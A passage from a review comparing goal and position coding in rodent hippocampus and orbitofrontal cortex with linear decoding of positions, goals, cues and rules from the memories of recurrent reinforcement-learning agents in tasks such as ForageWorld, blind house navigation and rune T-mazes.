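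The last comparison could also mean that the cells reflect how strongly the mouse expects water, since a mouse that slows at the wrong place may be less sure of its reward. Gauthier and Tank conclude only that the activity reflects some internal state of the mouse.

Whether such cells form a fixed group seems to depend on the part of the hippocampus. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in intermediate CA1 the same cells anticipated several reward locations. In dorsal CA1, more cells became active as the mouse neared the reward, but they were different cells when the reward was in a different place. A decoder fitted with the reward in one place might therefore fail when the reward moves, even though the cells still carry the information. The code can also change with training, as in an experiment described by Neuroscience News in which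 the hippocampal code in mice became predictive of reward over several weeks.

### A destination held in orbitofrontal cortex

*The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (Basu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2021) used a task that, unlike those described so far, required the animal to pick one destination out of many and hold it in mind. Rats ran on a two-metre track with ten water wells. Only two wells gave a reward at a time, and the rat had to alternate between them. After at least six correct choices in a row, the reward moved to a new pair. The researchers recorded 2,927 neurons in four rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that earlier work had linked to choice.

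The decoder used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of activity that best separate labelled groups, here the wells. Around the time the rat set off, the decoded well switched from the one the rat was leaving to the one it would run to. The destination became decodable 1.1 seconds before the rat moved and stayed decodable for the whole run. Wells that the rat only passed scored much lower.

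Error trials were the most informative test because only on those trials did the rat's target differ from the rewarded well. Basu and colleagues fitted the decoder on correct trials and applied it to the start of error trials, where it predicted the well the rat would wrongly choose as accurately as it had predicted the right one on correct trials. The activity therefore reflected the rat's choice rather than the location of the reward.

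The firing of individual neurons changed a great deal during a run, but the goals stayed distinct because the population's activity changed in a direction almost at right angles to the direction that separated the goals. A simple linear model, started from the activity at departure, could simulate the next 2.5 seconds of activity. On error trials, the simulated activity also came to indicate the wrong well. This suggests that the choice was largely settled by the time the rat left.

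Hippocampal activity also reflects choices, though less clearly. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes a T-maze experiment in which the activity of 15% of CA1 cells and 11% of subicular cells reflected the rat's choice and its outcome, on both current and earlier trials.

### Does replay predict the next choice?

When a rat pauses, place cells that represent other parts of the environment can fire in rapid sequence. These sequences, called replay, mostly occur during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus. Decoding a replay sequence gives a path that the rat is not currently running. Researchers disagree about whether such paths are plans or memories.

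*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides much of the evidence for planning. Four rats searched for chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. They found it at an unpredictable well, returned to a home well for more, and then searched again. The home well stayed the same within a day but changed between days. The unpredictable wells never repeated in the first 19 trials of a day, so each of those trips home was a new combination of start and destination.

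The researchers recorded 103 to 250 active cells per session and applied a Bayesian decoder to bursts of activity that occurred while the rats stood still. They found 2,028 sequences that traced a smooth path, each lasting about a tenth of a second and covering 40 to 199 cm. Sequences that occurred away from the home well ended there more often than anywhere else. They matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials.

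These results don't rule out memory as an explanation, because the home well was also the place that had most reliably provided a reward that day. Two other findings are harder to explain by memory. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the decoded paths still matched its future route, and the home well appeared in them less.

In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task that separates past from future goals. A rat visits a home port, keeps its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chooses among eight arms. One arm provides rewards until the rat has collected 4 to 15 of them. The reward then moves to another arm without warning, and the rat has to search for it. The wait at the central port leaves plenty of time for replay before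 each choice.

Four well-trained rats were neither more nor less likely to visit an arm next after replaying it. Testing for both effects was important because a rat could also plan by replaying an option it then rejects. Replay favoured arms that had reliably given reward in the past and arms the rat had not visited recently. The main results held with a simpler decoder. The researchers take the findings as evidence that replay maintains memories for later use.

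In the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), Loren Frank, who led the work with Anna Gillespie, says he had expected the results to support planning, but replay of the old goal continued for 10 to 20 trials after the rat had moved on. Brad Pfeiffer replies that in his own data, when a rat failed to go straight home, it tended to follow the path it had replayed. He concedes that this doesn't show that replay caused the rat to take that path. Frank's working hypothesis is that on such trials replay may be reactivating an old goal and perhaps biasing the rat towards it. György Buzsáki, who proposed a planning role for some replay in 2007, accepts that the eight-arm task favours replay of the past but notes that other tasks have given different results.

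The difference between the two tasks could matter, because Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to learn a new home every day, while Gillespie's had already received rewards in all eight arms many times. Pfeiffer expects that replay can serve both functions, with the balance depending on the task. Evidence from humans fits this view. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After seeing the outcome, they were more likely to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past.

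Other work on rodents gives less support to the idea that replay is used for planning. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that, in a maze with safe and shock arms, most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials and very little at the choice point. Pfeiffer's (2018) review, *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, raises a third possibility, that replay is a by-product of existing connections between the cells.

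Interrupting ripples has not settled whether replayed paths are plans or memories. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation triggered by ripples in awake animals impaired working memory. Such stimulation would disrupt both plans and memories, so the impairment is consistent with either account. Settling the question would require changing which path the animal replays and then observing where the animal goes.

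### Changing the activity

Robinson and colleagues (2020) had mice perform a spatial memory task on a virtual track and identified place cells for locations that mattered in the task. Activating a small number of these cells with light was enough to bias the animals' behaviour. Because the cells represented locations, the result is more direct evidence about where a mouse thinks it is than about where it wants to go.

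Basu and colleagues interfered with the goal code. They made orbitofrontal neurons in three rats sensitive to light and drove them with laser pulses that didn't affect the rats' movement. Six seconds of pulses caused more errors at the start of a run than when the rat began to lick at a well. Performance largely recovered on the next trial, so the rats had not forgotten the task. The timing suggests that the activity matters most while the rat is settling on a destination. But the pulses only disrupted the code and did not make it represent a well the experimenters had chosen, so the experiment does not meet the full test for causal use.

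*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal when the hippocampus isn't working, which also suggests that some goal-directed navigation doesn't need it. A brain region may therefore carry an accurate goal signal that the animal doesn't need for a given task.

### Grid cells and finding an unmarked place

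Grid cells could in principle supply the direction and distance to a goal. Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, show how this might work along a single line. If three grid modules repeat every 50, 30 and 20 cm and the goal is 75 cm ahead, the goal's position within the repeating pattern is half a repeat ahead of the animal's in the first module, half a repeat in the second and three quarters in the third. Each module alone fits several distances (the first fits 25, 75 or 125 cm, for example), but within a range of 300 cm, only 75 cm fits all three. In two dimensions, the same calculation along a second axis gives the full vector.

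For this to work, the lattice must stay fixed to the environment as the animal moves. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, found that it often doesn't. Nine mice ran repeatedly along a 200 cm virtual track and had to stop in a reward zone. On some trials a visual cue marked the zone, and on others the mice had to find it by judging how far they had run.

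A cell anchored to the track fires at the same positions on every lap. An unanchored cell that fires every 70 cm would fire at 70 and 140 cm on one lap and at 10, 80 and 150 cm on the next, because the 70 cm spacing continues from one lap to the next without resetting. Of 103 grid cells, 68 were anchored over the whole session, 32 were unanchored and 3 had no regular pattern. Most cells switched between anchored and unanchored firing within a session, usually together with the other grid cells.

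With the cue visible, the mice did about equally well whether or not their grid cells were anchored. Without it, they stopped in the reward zone more often when the grid cells were anchored. General inattention is an unlikely explanation for this difference, since inattentive mice should have done worse on the cued trials too.

Clark and Nolan relied on natural variation in anchoring, so a mouse that lost track of its position for some other reason could show both the unanchored firing and the missed stop. On trials with neither cue nor reward, the association appeared when the researchers compared whole sessions but was not statistically significant when they compared periods within sessions. In a few sessions, mice found the zone well even though their grid cells were mostly unanchored.

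Vector calculations face a related problem in the experiment described earlier, in which mice returned home from a lever. Peng and colleagues found that the lattice shifted without rotating when it re-anchored to the lever. Directions could therefore carry over between the reference frames, but comparing positions would first require correcting for the shift.

### What carries over to artificial agents

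The experimental designs from animal studies transfer best to recurrent agents. Researchers should vary the target independently of the agent's position and recent rewards, and analyse errors separately, as Basu and colleagues did. They also need to check that a goal decoder isn't relying on the agent's current movement or its expectation of reward, which the value head needs anyway.

Researchers have far better access to an agent's network than to any animal's brain, because they can read every unit. In an animal, if reward cells make up 0.8% of a population, a random sample of 100 cells has about a 45% chance of containing none. Failing to find a goal in an agent is therefore stronger evidence that the goal is absent than it would be in a rat, whose destination may be stored in a region that nobody recorded. The decoder may still miss a goal stored in a format it can't read.

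Researchers can run an almost unlimited number of trials on a recurrent agent and start them from exactly the same state. They can copy a hidden state, change one copy, and run both forward with the same observations until the agent's behaviour diverges. Basu and colleagues had to infer the effect of six seconds of stimulation from nine sessions in three rats, comparing trials that never started from identical states.

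Replay applies least well to recurrent agents, because they have no spikes and update their memory once per observation. They therefore have no pauses in which a whole path could run through the memory in a tenth of a second. Unless the designers add extra updates, any information about the agent's future path has to be in the same hidden states that the agent uses to act.

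## Decoding where an agent has been and where it will go

A simulator records an agent's position at every step, which provides the labels for decoding its past and future positions. The interpretation of a successful decoder depends on how the agent got the information. If the network receives the agent's position as an input, or is trained to report it, finding position in the hidden state is expected.

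### Position in ForageWorld

ForageWorld, the foraging simulation, generates a new 96-by-96 arena for each episode and starts the agent at the centre. The agent therefore can't learn the food locations during training and has to discover them in each episode. Its reward at each step depends on how many of four quantities (health, food, water and energy) are above half their maximum. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 3 billion steps.

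The trained agents began an episode by walking in widening loops around the centre, with each loop in a new direction. Once they had covered much of the arena, they walked more directly between food patches they had already found. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Foraging well here takes memory, but the behaviour doesn't show what the memory contains.

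The ridge decoders described earlier recovered allocentric (arena-based) position from the hidden state better than the average-displacement baseline, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Decoding of egocentric (body-based) position stayed at chance. Allocentric decoding improved over training.

A range of 50 to 100 steps is long for this arena, whose edge is only 48 squares from the start. Expert agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the decoders covered roughly the time between meals. A single decoder also worked across many arenas with different layouts, so it didn't depend on any one arena's landmarks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to the arenas all having the same size and orientation.

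They also trained agents with about 90% of the network's weights set to zero. These agents foraged about as well as the others, and their positions were somewhat easier to decode. In both kinds of agent, the decoders for past and future positions put weight on many of the same units, with less overlap at longer lags. The decoder weights are only a rough guide to what each unit does, because ridge regression spreads weight across correlated units.

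### Without the auxiliary loss, decoding fell to chance

The agents in these experiments had a third output head, next to the policy and value heads, which reported the agent's position relative to its starting point. Training penalised errors in this report through an auxiliary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + 0.025 \cdot \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ is the reported position, and the squared error is averaged over time steps. The agent never received $p_t$ as an input, so it had to keep track of its position itself.

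When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the loss that trained the agent to report its current position, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions. The experiment therefore shows that a linear decoder can recover positions some way into the past and future when an agent is trained to report its current one, but not that an agent trained only on reward comes to remember where it has been.

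Accurate decoding of current position is close to guaranteed, because the position head and the ridge decoder read the same hidden state and the loss directly trains the network to make current position easy to read out. The researchers also chose the weight of 0.025 partly for how well the hidden state encoded position. The results at long lags are more informative, because the loss doesn't directly reward information about where the agent was 50 steps earlier or will be 50 steps later.

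Agents without the loss did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that this was because these agents couldn't encode their position. But removing the loss had little effect on how the agents moved, so their movement patterns don't seem to require a position code that a linear decoder can read. The agents may have stored locations in a form that ridge regression misses, or used a simpler strategy that doesn't track position. A more flexible decoder might help distinguish these two possibilities.

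In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the position-reporting objective as their one domain-specific change to a standard agent. They note that most animals track their position in some way. This is a good reason to include the objective in a model of an animal, but it doesn't show whether reward alone would produce the same memory.

### Inferring goals from the choice of food patch

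The ForageWorld study also examines its agents' goals, but through their behaviour rather than their hidden states. The researchers used logistic regression to predict whether an agent would return to a food patch based on its history with that patch. The data covered 7,978 decisions by five agents.

| Agent's history with the patch | Coefficient | Patches the agents favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit | −0.598 | Visited recently |
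| Cows seen there | +0.531 | More cows |
| Error in reported position while there | +0.095 | Larger error |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | Fewer predators |
| Past eating | −0.080 | Less eaten |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | Shorter stays |
| Past drinking | +0.007 | No clear preference |

The paper's main text describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer. However, the negative coefficient shown here, taken from the full regression output in the appendix, indicates a small preference for patches where it had stayed for less time.

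The two large coefficients have explanations that don't involve a remembered goal. The regression leaves out the distance from the agent to each patch. Patches that an agent visited recently are often nearby, so an agent that ate whatever was close would also seem to prefer them. The preference for cows may come partly from counting a choice only if the agent ends up eating, since an agent wandering at random would eat more often where there were more cows.

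The model also predicts individual choices poorly. Its reported log-likelihood implies that it gave the agent's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip. The regression finds consistent tendencies across thousands of decisions, but it is of little use for identifying what an agent is seeking at a given moment. A direct test would be to train a decoder to predict the next patch from the hidden state before the agent sets off, as Basu and colleagues did for rats running to wells.

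### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents without any auxiliary loss. The agents moved through 3D scans of real houses and had to reach a point given by its coordinates relative to the start. They had no sight or touch. At every step they received the target's coordinates and their own exact position and heading, and could move 25 cm forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

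Because these agents receive their position as an input, they don't need path integration, and decoding their current position would prove very little. They receive no information about the walls, so they can only discover them by walking into them. If an agent tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A linear classifier decoded from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers was enough for 96% accuracy.

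The agents reached the target in 95% of episodes, in houses they had never encountered. To test how much this depended on memory, the researchers rebuilt the memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With a single observation, the success rate was close to zero, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. This is better evidence that the agents use their memory than a decoder could provide, because limiting the memory changes their behaviour. But the test doesn't identify which contents of the memory matter, and it puts the agents in a situation they never met in training. Agents trained with a limited memory from the start did better, but even those with the longest limit tested, 256 steps, didn't match agents with unlimited memory.

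Wijmans and colleagues then decoded past positions, using small neural networks that they tested in new houses. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a baseline decoder that received the memory from an unrelated trajectory. Decoding was less accurate for detours in which the agent had looped back on itself. The memory therefore seems to lose parts of the route that don't help the agent reach its target.

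Another decoder predicted a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, where 100% would be a perfect match, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same paths. The decoder often predicted walls that the agent had never touched. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, the decoder might add a parallel one to make a corridor. That second wall probably comes from the decoder's training on houses, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory alone isn't sufficient to predict unseen space.

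The floor-plan result did not clearly extend to agents that could see. With a depth camera, a trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on overlap than an untrained agent's (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it.

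### Moving a memory into a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether one agent's memory could help another agent navigate. After the first agent reached its target, they copied its final memory into a second agent and sent that agent on the same trip. They measured efficiency as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failed trips counting as zero. The first agents averaged 62.9% and the second agents 85.0%.

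This comparison overstates what the memory contributed, because the researchers left out trips on which the first agent had failed, and this raised the second agents' average. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with a blank memory. Agents given the transplanted memory outperformed them by 13 percentage points. Memories from an untrained network were no better than blank ones, so the benefit depends on what the first agent had learned to store.

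The memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the target back to the start, so it can't be only a list of actions to repeat. The second agents cut out many of the first agents' detours and crossed some floor that the first agents had not. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path when it travelled to the target, and 0.55 metres on the return trip.

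The second agent had the same design as the first but its own weights, and the researchers had trained it to navigate with memories from the first. It was in effect a decoder that outputs a route. The transplant shows that the memory contains enough information for a shorter route, in a form that a recurrent policy can learn to use. It doesn't show whether the first agent would have used that information on a second trip.

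In one version of the experiment, the second agents received no position or heading. They often completed trips of up to about five metres, which required keeping track of their own movements. Their training had no position-reporting loss but included an extra reward for turning towards the shortest route. Under these conditions, reward was enough to produce some path integration.

### Simulated electric fish

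Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings by producing brief electrical discharges, which other fish can also detect. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (Singh, Johnson-Yu et al., 2025) trained groups of simulated fish to forage, each with a 512-unit GRU and no loss for reporting position. The training was repeated with 20 random seeds, but the decoding results for foraging come from only one network, the one that ranked highest on criteria such as total food eaten and how consistently larger fish ate more.

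The researchers tested linear decoders on whole episodes left out of the fitting, and subtracted the score of a baseline that always predicts the average. This split is stricter than ForageWorld's, where the test data came from later in the same episodes used for fitting. The distance to the nearest other fish was the easiest variable to decode, followed by signals from the receptors that detect other fish at long range. The distance and direction of food tended to be easier to decode when the food was close enough to sense.

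These variables describe the present, and the fish's current observation already contains many of them. The network computes its hidden state partly from that observation, so decoding them from the hidden state is weak evidence of memory. To isolate memory's contribution, a researcher would have to fit a second decoder to the observation alone and check whether the hidden-state decoder is more accurate.

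The result for distance to another fish doesn't require memory either. The long-range receptors work up to 100 cm but don't directly signal distance, and the other receptors detect fish only within about 10 cm. But the presence or absence of a signal from each type of receptor is enough to separate near, middling and far, and a linear decoder could do fairly well with that.

The study's most useful result for decoding goals comes from fish trained separately to swim to a stationary target fish. Like real fish, they approached along curves that followed the target's electric field. Their hidden states predicted the angle between their heading and the local field much better than the angle between their heading and the target. A researcher who had tried to decode only the angle to the target might have concluded that the network barely represented the direction of its goal.

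### Does decoding the future amount to planning?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2026) call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". Planning usually means working out where possible actions would lead before choosing one. But a future position can be decodable without planning. The simplest reason is that a slow agent can't get far from its current position.

Walls also make the future easier to predict. An agent at the northern edge of its arena can't go further north, so on average its next 100 steps will take it south. It must have come from the south too. If the lag is so long that the two positions are unrelated, and both are equally spread around the centre, the first position alone accounts for half the variance in the displacement between them. A decoder that recovered only the agent's current position could therefore beat a baseline that always predicts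 the average displacement, for both the past and the future.

The auxiliary loss rewards only reports of the current position, yet removing it also made future positions undecodable. This result is consistent with the decoders predicting future positions from the current one, but also with the agent needing to know where it is in order to plan. A better baseline would predict future displacement from the agent's true position and its last few moves. Only the accuracy gained by adding the hidden state to this baseline could be evidence of a plan.

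Results from the blind agents are more modest. Wijmans and colleagues could predict future positions better than chance about 10 steps ahead, but not at much longer lags. The step counts aren't directly comparable with ForageWorld's, because a blind agent needs nine steps to turn a right angle and the baselines differ. The decoders made their largest errors when an agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues argue that an agent trained to reach its target quickly would not have taken a path if it had known it would have to turn back. On this view, the memory reflects where the agent expects to go, even if it ends up elsewhere. This would be consistent with the memory holding a plan, but the agent's inputs include the target's coordinates, and a decoder that always predicted progress towards the target would make the same mistakes.

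Evidence would be more convincing if it came from cases where an agent's position and recent movements don't determine its next move. Suppose an agent reaches the same junction many times from the same direction, with the same view, and sometimes turns left and sometimes right. If a decoder can predict the turn well before the junction, the hidden state contains information about the choice beyond the agent's position and recent movements. That information could still be a destination the agent has already chosen without comparing alternatives. To find out whether the agent relies on a decoded route, researchers have to change that route in the hidden state and see whether the agent follows the new one. Researchers have tried this on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

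## Decoding goals, cues and rules from agent memory

A goal is easiest to isolate when it differs from anything the agent has seen. The T-maze with runes has this property because a rune in the corridor can reverse the cue's meaning. Shchendrigin and colleagues built harder versions of this maze and decoded the cue, the active rules and the required turn from several parts of an agent's memory.

### Cue, rule and target in the rune maze

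The hardest version has three runes. Invert swaps the correct side, SkipNext cancels the next rune, and RepeatPrev applies the last effective rune again. Each appears in 80% of episodes, and their order is random. An agent that sees a "left" cue and then crosses Invert and then SkipNext must turn right. If it crosses them in the opposite order, SkipNext cancels Invert and the agent must turn left.

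As in the simpler maze, an agent can either update its target at each rune (an online solution) or keep the cue and the effect of the runes separate until the junction (a deferred solution). An online solution needs 10 distinct memory states to handle every possible sequence of these runes, and a deferred one uses 20.

The agent, ALER, has a 256-unit LSTM and ten extra memory slots. At each step it retrieves a vector from the slots, mixes it with the hidden state through a learned gate, and passes the mixture to the policy and value heads. After training the agent with PPO, the researchers fitted linear decoders to its memory at the junction. They scored the decoders by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across the variable's values, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over three agents.

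| Variable | LSTM hidden state | Memory slots |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cue | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Whether the target is inverted | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Whether the next rune will be skipped | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Required turn | 0.70 | 0.57 |

A decoder could recover the cue almost perfectly, but not the required turn, even though these agents had a success rate of 1.00 on 300 separate test episodes. Under the maze's rules, the required turn matches the cue in about 58% of episodes. A decoder that recovered only the cue would therefore score about 0.58 on the required turn, so the score of 0.70 is modest.

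A deferred solution could explain the gap. The memory might store the cue along one direction and the inversion along another. The four combinations would then form the corners of a square, with "turn left" at two diagonally opposite corners (a left cue that is not inverted and a right cue that is). No straight line separates these corners from the other two, so even if the memory stored both quantities perfectly, a ridge decoder trained on the required turn would do no better than one that read the cue alone. ALER's policy head has two hidden layers, so it can combine the two quantities to work out the goal even when a linear decoder can't read the goal from the memory.

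Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that ALER's memory follows the deferred solution, with the slots holding the cue and the LSTM tracking the runes. The evidence for this division is mixed. The slots represent the cue better than they represent the rules, but the LSTM represents the cue even better than the slots do. The LSTM's score of 0.70 for the required turn also suggests that it had partly computed the target. In the simpler maze with only an Invert rune, the hidden state scored 1.00 for the cue, the inversion and the required turn, so the agent had worked out its target by the time it reached the junction and had also kept the cue.

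The decoders could also have missed a weak code for the turn, because each had weights for 256 units but only 96 training episodes and 32 test episodes.

When the researchers fitted and tested the decoders only on successful episodes, accuracy for the required turn rose from 0.70 to 0.87 in the hidden state and from 0.64 to 0.89 in the mixture that the policy head reads. This may be because the memory holds the wrong turn when the agent is about to fail, much as neural activity in Basu and colleagues' rats indicated the well that a rat would wrongly choose. But failures would have to make up roughly a quarter of the episodes to account for the whole increase, which is hard to reconcile with the agents' near-perfect success elsewhere. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, so the increase is weak evidence about how the agents store their target.

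Blocking a vector can also hurt an agent's performance even when the variable of interest is hard to decode from it. Decoding the required turn from the vector retrieved from the slots scored only 0.42, which is no better than guessing. But when the researchers blocked this vector, so that the policy head read only the hidden state, success fell from 1.00 to 0.72. The vector may carry something else that the policy head needs, or blocking it may have given the head inputs unlike those in its training.

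### An old cue that remains decodable

In another maze, each corridor shows a new cue that replaces the last one, so the goal changes many times within an episode. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested ALER on 20 corridors in a row, each 50 steps long. At the junctions, decoders recovered the current cue from the hidden state with an accuracy of 1.00 and the previous corridor's cue with an accuracy of 0.98, although the agent no longer needed the previous cue.

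Successive cues might be related, so the researchers repeated the test with the current cue held fixed. Accuracy for the old cue was 0.99, compared with 0.48 after they shuffled the labels. The hidden state therefore still carried information about the old cue, independently of the current one. A researcher who decoded only the old cue could easily mistake a goal the agent had already dropped for the one it was pursuing.

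A decoder fitted in 20-step corridors read the current cue in 50-step corridors with an accuracy of 0.95. The equivalent decoder for the old cue fell to 0.52, although a newly fitted one worked well. So the code for the current cue was stable, while the code for the old cue changed with elapsed time. A policy head with fixed weights can use a stable code more easily, so testing whether a decoder transfers could help find the variables an agent is using. This evidence is indirect, since an unused variable could also have a stable code.

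### Game knowledge in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) made an early large-scale attempt to decode task variables from a reward-trained memory. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, they trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, on a map that changes every game. The agents saw only the screen from their own viewpoint. Their memory combined an external store with two LSTMs, one updated at every step and the other less often.

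The researchers defined 200 yes-or-no features of the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, whether it had seen its teammate recently and whether it would soon be in the opponent's base. They fitted a logistic regression to decode each feature, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on games left out of the fitting. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50%. The decoder for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for the same feature in a baseline agent trained by self-play.

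Some features came to depend on very few units. After about 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag was spread across many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit represented it and was active only when the teammate had the flag. Features also became decodable in an order that made sense for the task. Features of the agent's own base came first, followed by the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later by tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

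Tracking a code through training can require new labels at each stage, because a label such as "the agent will step here next" depends on what the agent does and so changes as the agent learns. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which decodes a Sokoban agent's future actions from its memory, uses a new dataset for each stage of training. The Capture the Flag features that refer to the future also depend on the agent's behavior and change as it learns.

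Jaderberg and colleagues say the knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning. Nobody trained the agents to report the 200 features, so the result avoids the main problem with decoding position in ForageWorld. But the agents also had auxiliary losses for predicting rewards and for learning to control what appeared on screen, and these may have helped shape the memory. The screen also displayed the status of the flags, so the agents could represent some of the features without memory. Features about the past are better evidence of memory, and Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agent represented those particularly well.

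Most of the features are task variables rather than goals. "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" comes closest to a goal, but an agent already running towards that base will probably arrive whether or not its memory represents the base as a destination.

### Destinations and rules that change

More recent work has used tasks where the agent must remember a destination it can't see. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone with a 64-unit LSTM to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. The destination changed between episodes. The drone received the destination's distance and direction for five steps, then flew for 40 steps without them. An agent without memory succeeded only about 10% of the time with three other aircraft, while the recurrent agent learned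 to fly among ten.

Linear decoders recovered the drone's position from the hidden state with scores of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and its next action with a score of 0.91, the highest of any variable. Neither result is strong evidence of memory, because the drone's observations include its distances to the edges of the airspace, which nearly determine its position, and the policy head computes the next action from the same hidden state. Decoders for the drone's position 30 steps earlier, and for its distance to the nearest aircraft at that time, scored 0.55 to 0.64. The drone moves at most 4.5 metres in 30 steps, in a 20-metre arena, so its current position explains part of those scores.

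In the study's main experiment, a supervisor disturbed the agent's memory by taking control of the drone for 10 or 20 steps and then handing it back. Afterwards, the decoders recovered less information from the hidden state, particularly about the past and the agent's next action. Conrad and colleagues compared each flight with an identical one that had no interruption. Among the quarter of flights that lost the least decodable information, 39% failed where the uninterrupted flight succeeded, compared with 54% among the quarter that lost the most. This association remained after the researchers accounted for the drone's displacement, its heading and its distance from the nearest aircraft.

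They also copied the memory of an interrupted drone into its uninterrupted counterpart, without changing that drone's physical state. Collisions rose by 4.6%. This is evidence that the memory affects behaviour, but because the copy replaced every remembered variable at once, the result can't show whether the drone lost track of its destination, the other aircraft or something else.

*HRM-Agent* (2025) looks for a planned route in the memory of a recurrent agent that navigates changing mazes. The agent updates its memory several times between moves, and the memory settles towards a final state. It settled faster when the agent carried over its memory from the previous move, and the memory started further from its final state when the maze had changed. The paper interprets these results as support for the idea that the memory contains a path to the goal, but they would also appear if the memory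 held a map of the maze or an estimate of the remaining distance. A decoder trained to predict the next several squares would be a more specific test.

A network can also learn to partly represent subgoals by predicting the behaviour of others, rather than from reward. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer, which has no recurrent memory, to predict recorded goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Linear decoders identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy from the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards.

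*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with the hippocampus for rules. Rats in a T-maze started from the north or the south and had to work out by trial and error which of two rules applied. Under the allocentric rule, the reward stayed in the same arm wherever the rat started, while under the egocentric rule it was always on the same side of the rat's body. The researchers trained a DQN agent on a simulated version of the task and compared it with recordings of 612 CA1 neurons. The agent had a GRU followed by a second layer that stood in for CA1.

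Demixed principal component analysis is a method for finding directions in activity that each reflect one labelled variable, here the rule, the time within a trial and whether the choice was correct. In this analysis, the activity of the recurrent agent's second layer separated the two rules, as did the activity of the rats' neurons. Differences related to the rule accounted for 27% of the explained variance in the agent and 37% in the rats. An agent without recurrence did not separate the rules in this way, but it had also failed to learn the allocentric task. It turned right every time, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting point.

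Unlike the rats, the agent did not have to infer the rule. The researchers gave it a separate output head for each rule and switched heads when the rule changed, so it did not need to store the current rule in memory. The separation between rules in its memory may partly reflect the different routes it took under each one. DeepMind's navigation agent similarly receives a code for its goal as an input. Decoding the rule or goal from either agent's memory would therefore not show that the agent had inferred it.

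### How the training method affects what is decodable

A network may be able to store a task variable but not learn to do so from reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this with hidden automata, small machines that change state as they read symbols. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state, which in the parity task, for example, requires an even number of 1s.

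A GRU trained with supervision to report the correct state did so perfectly. Training the same kind of network on reward was much less reliable. With A2C, a simpler algorithm than PPO, agents in the parity task did no better than random play, and the state could not be decoded. Five times as much training didn't help. With PPO, reward improved, but decoding accuracy was only 13 to 20 percentage points above the baseline, compared with about 46 for the supervised network. In a task that required counting in threes, PPO agents did much better, and so did A2C agents after longer training.

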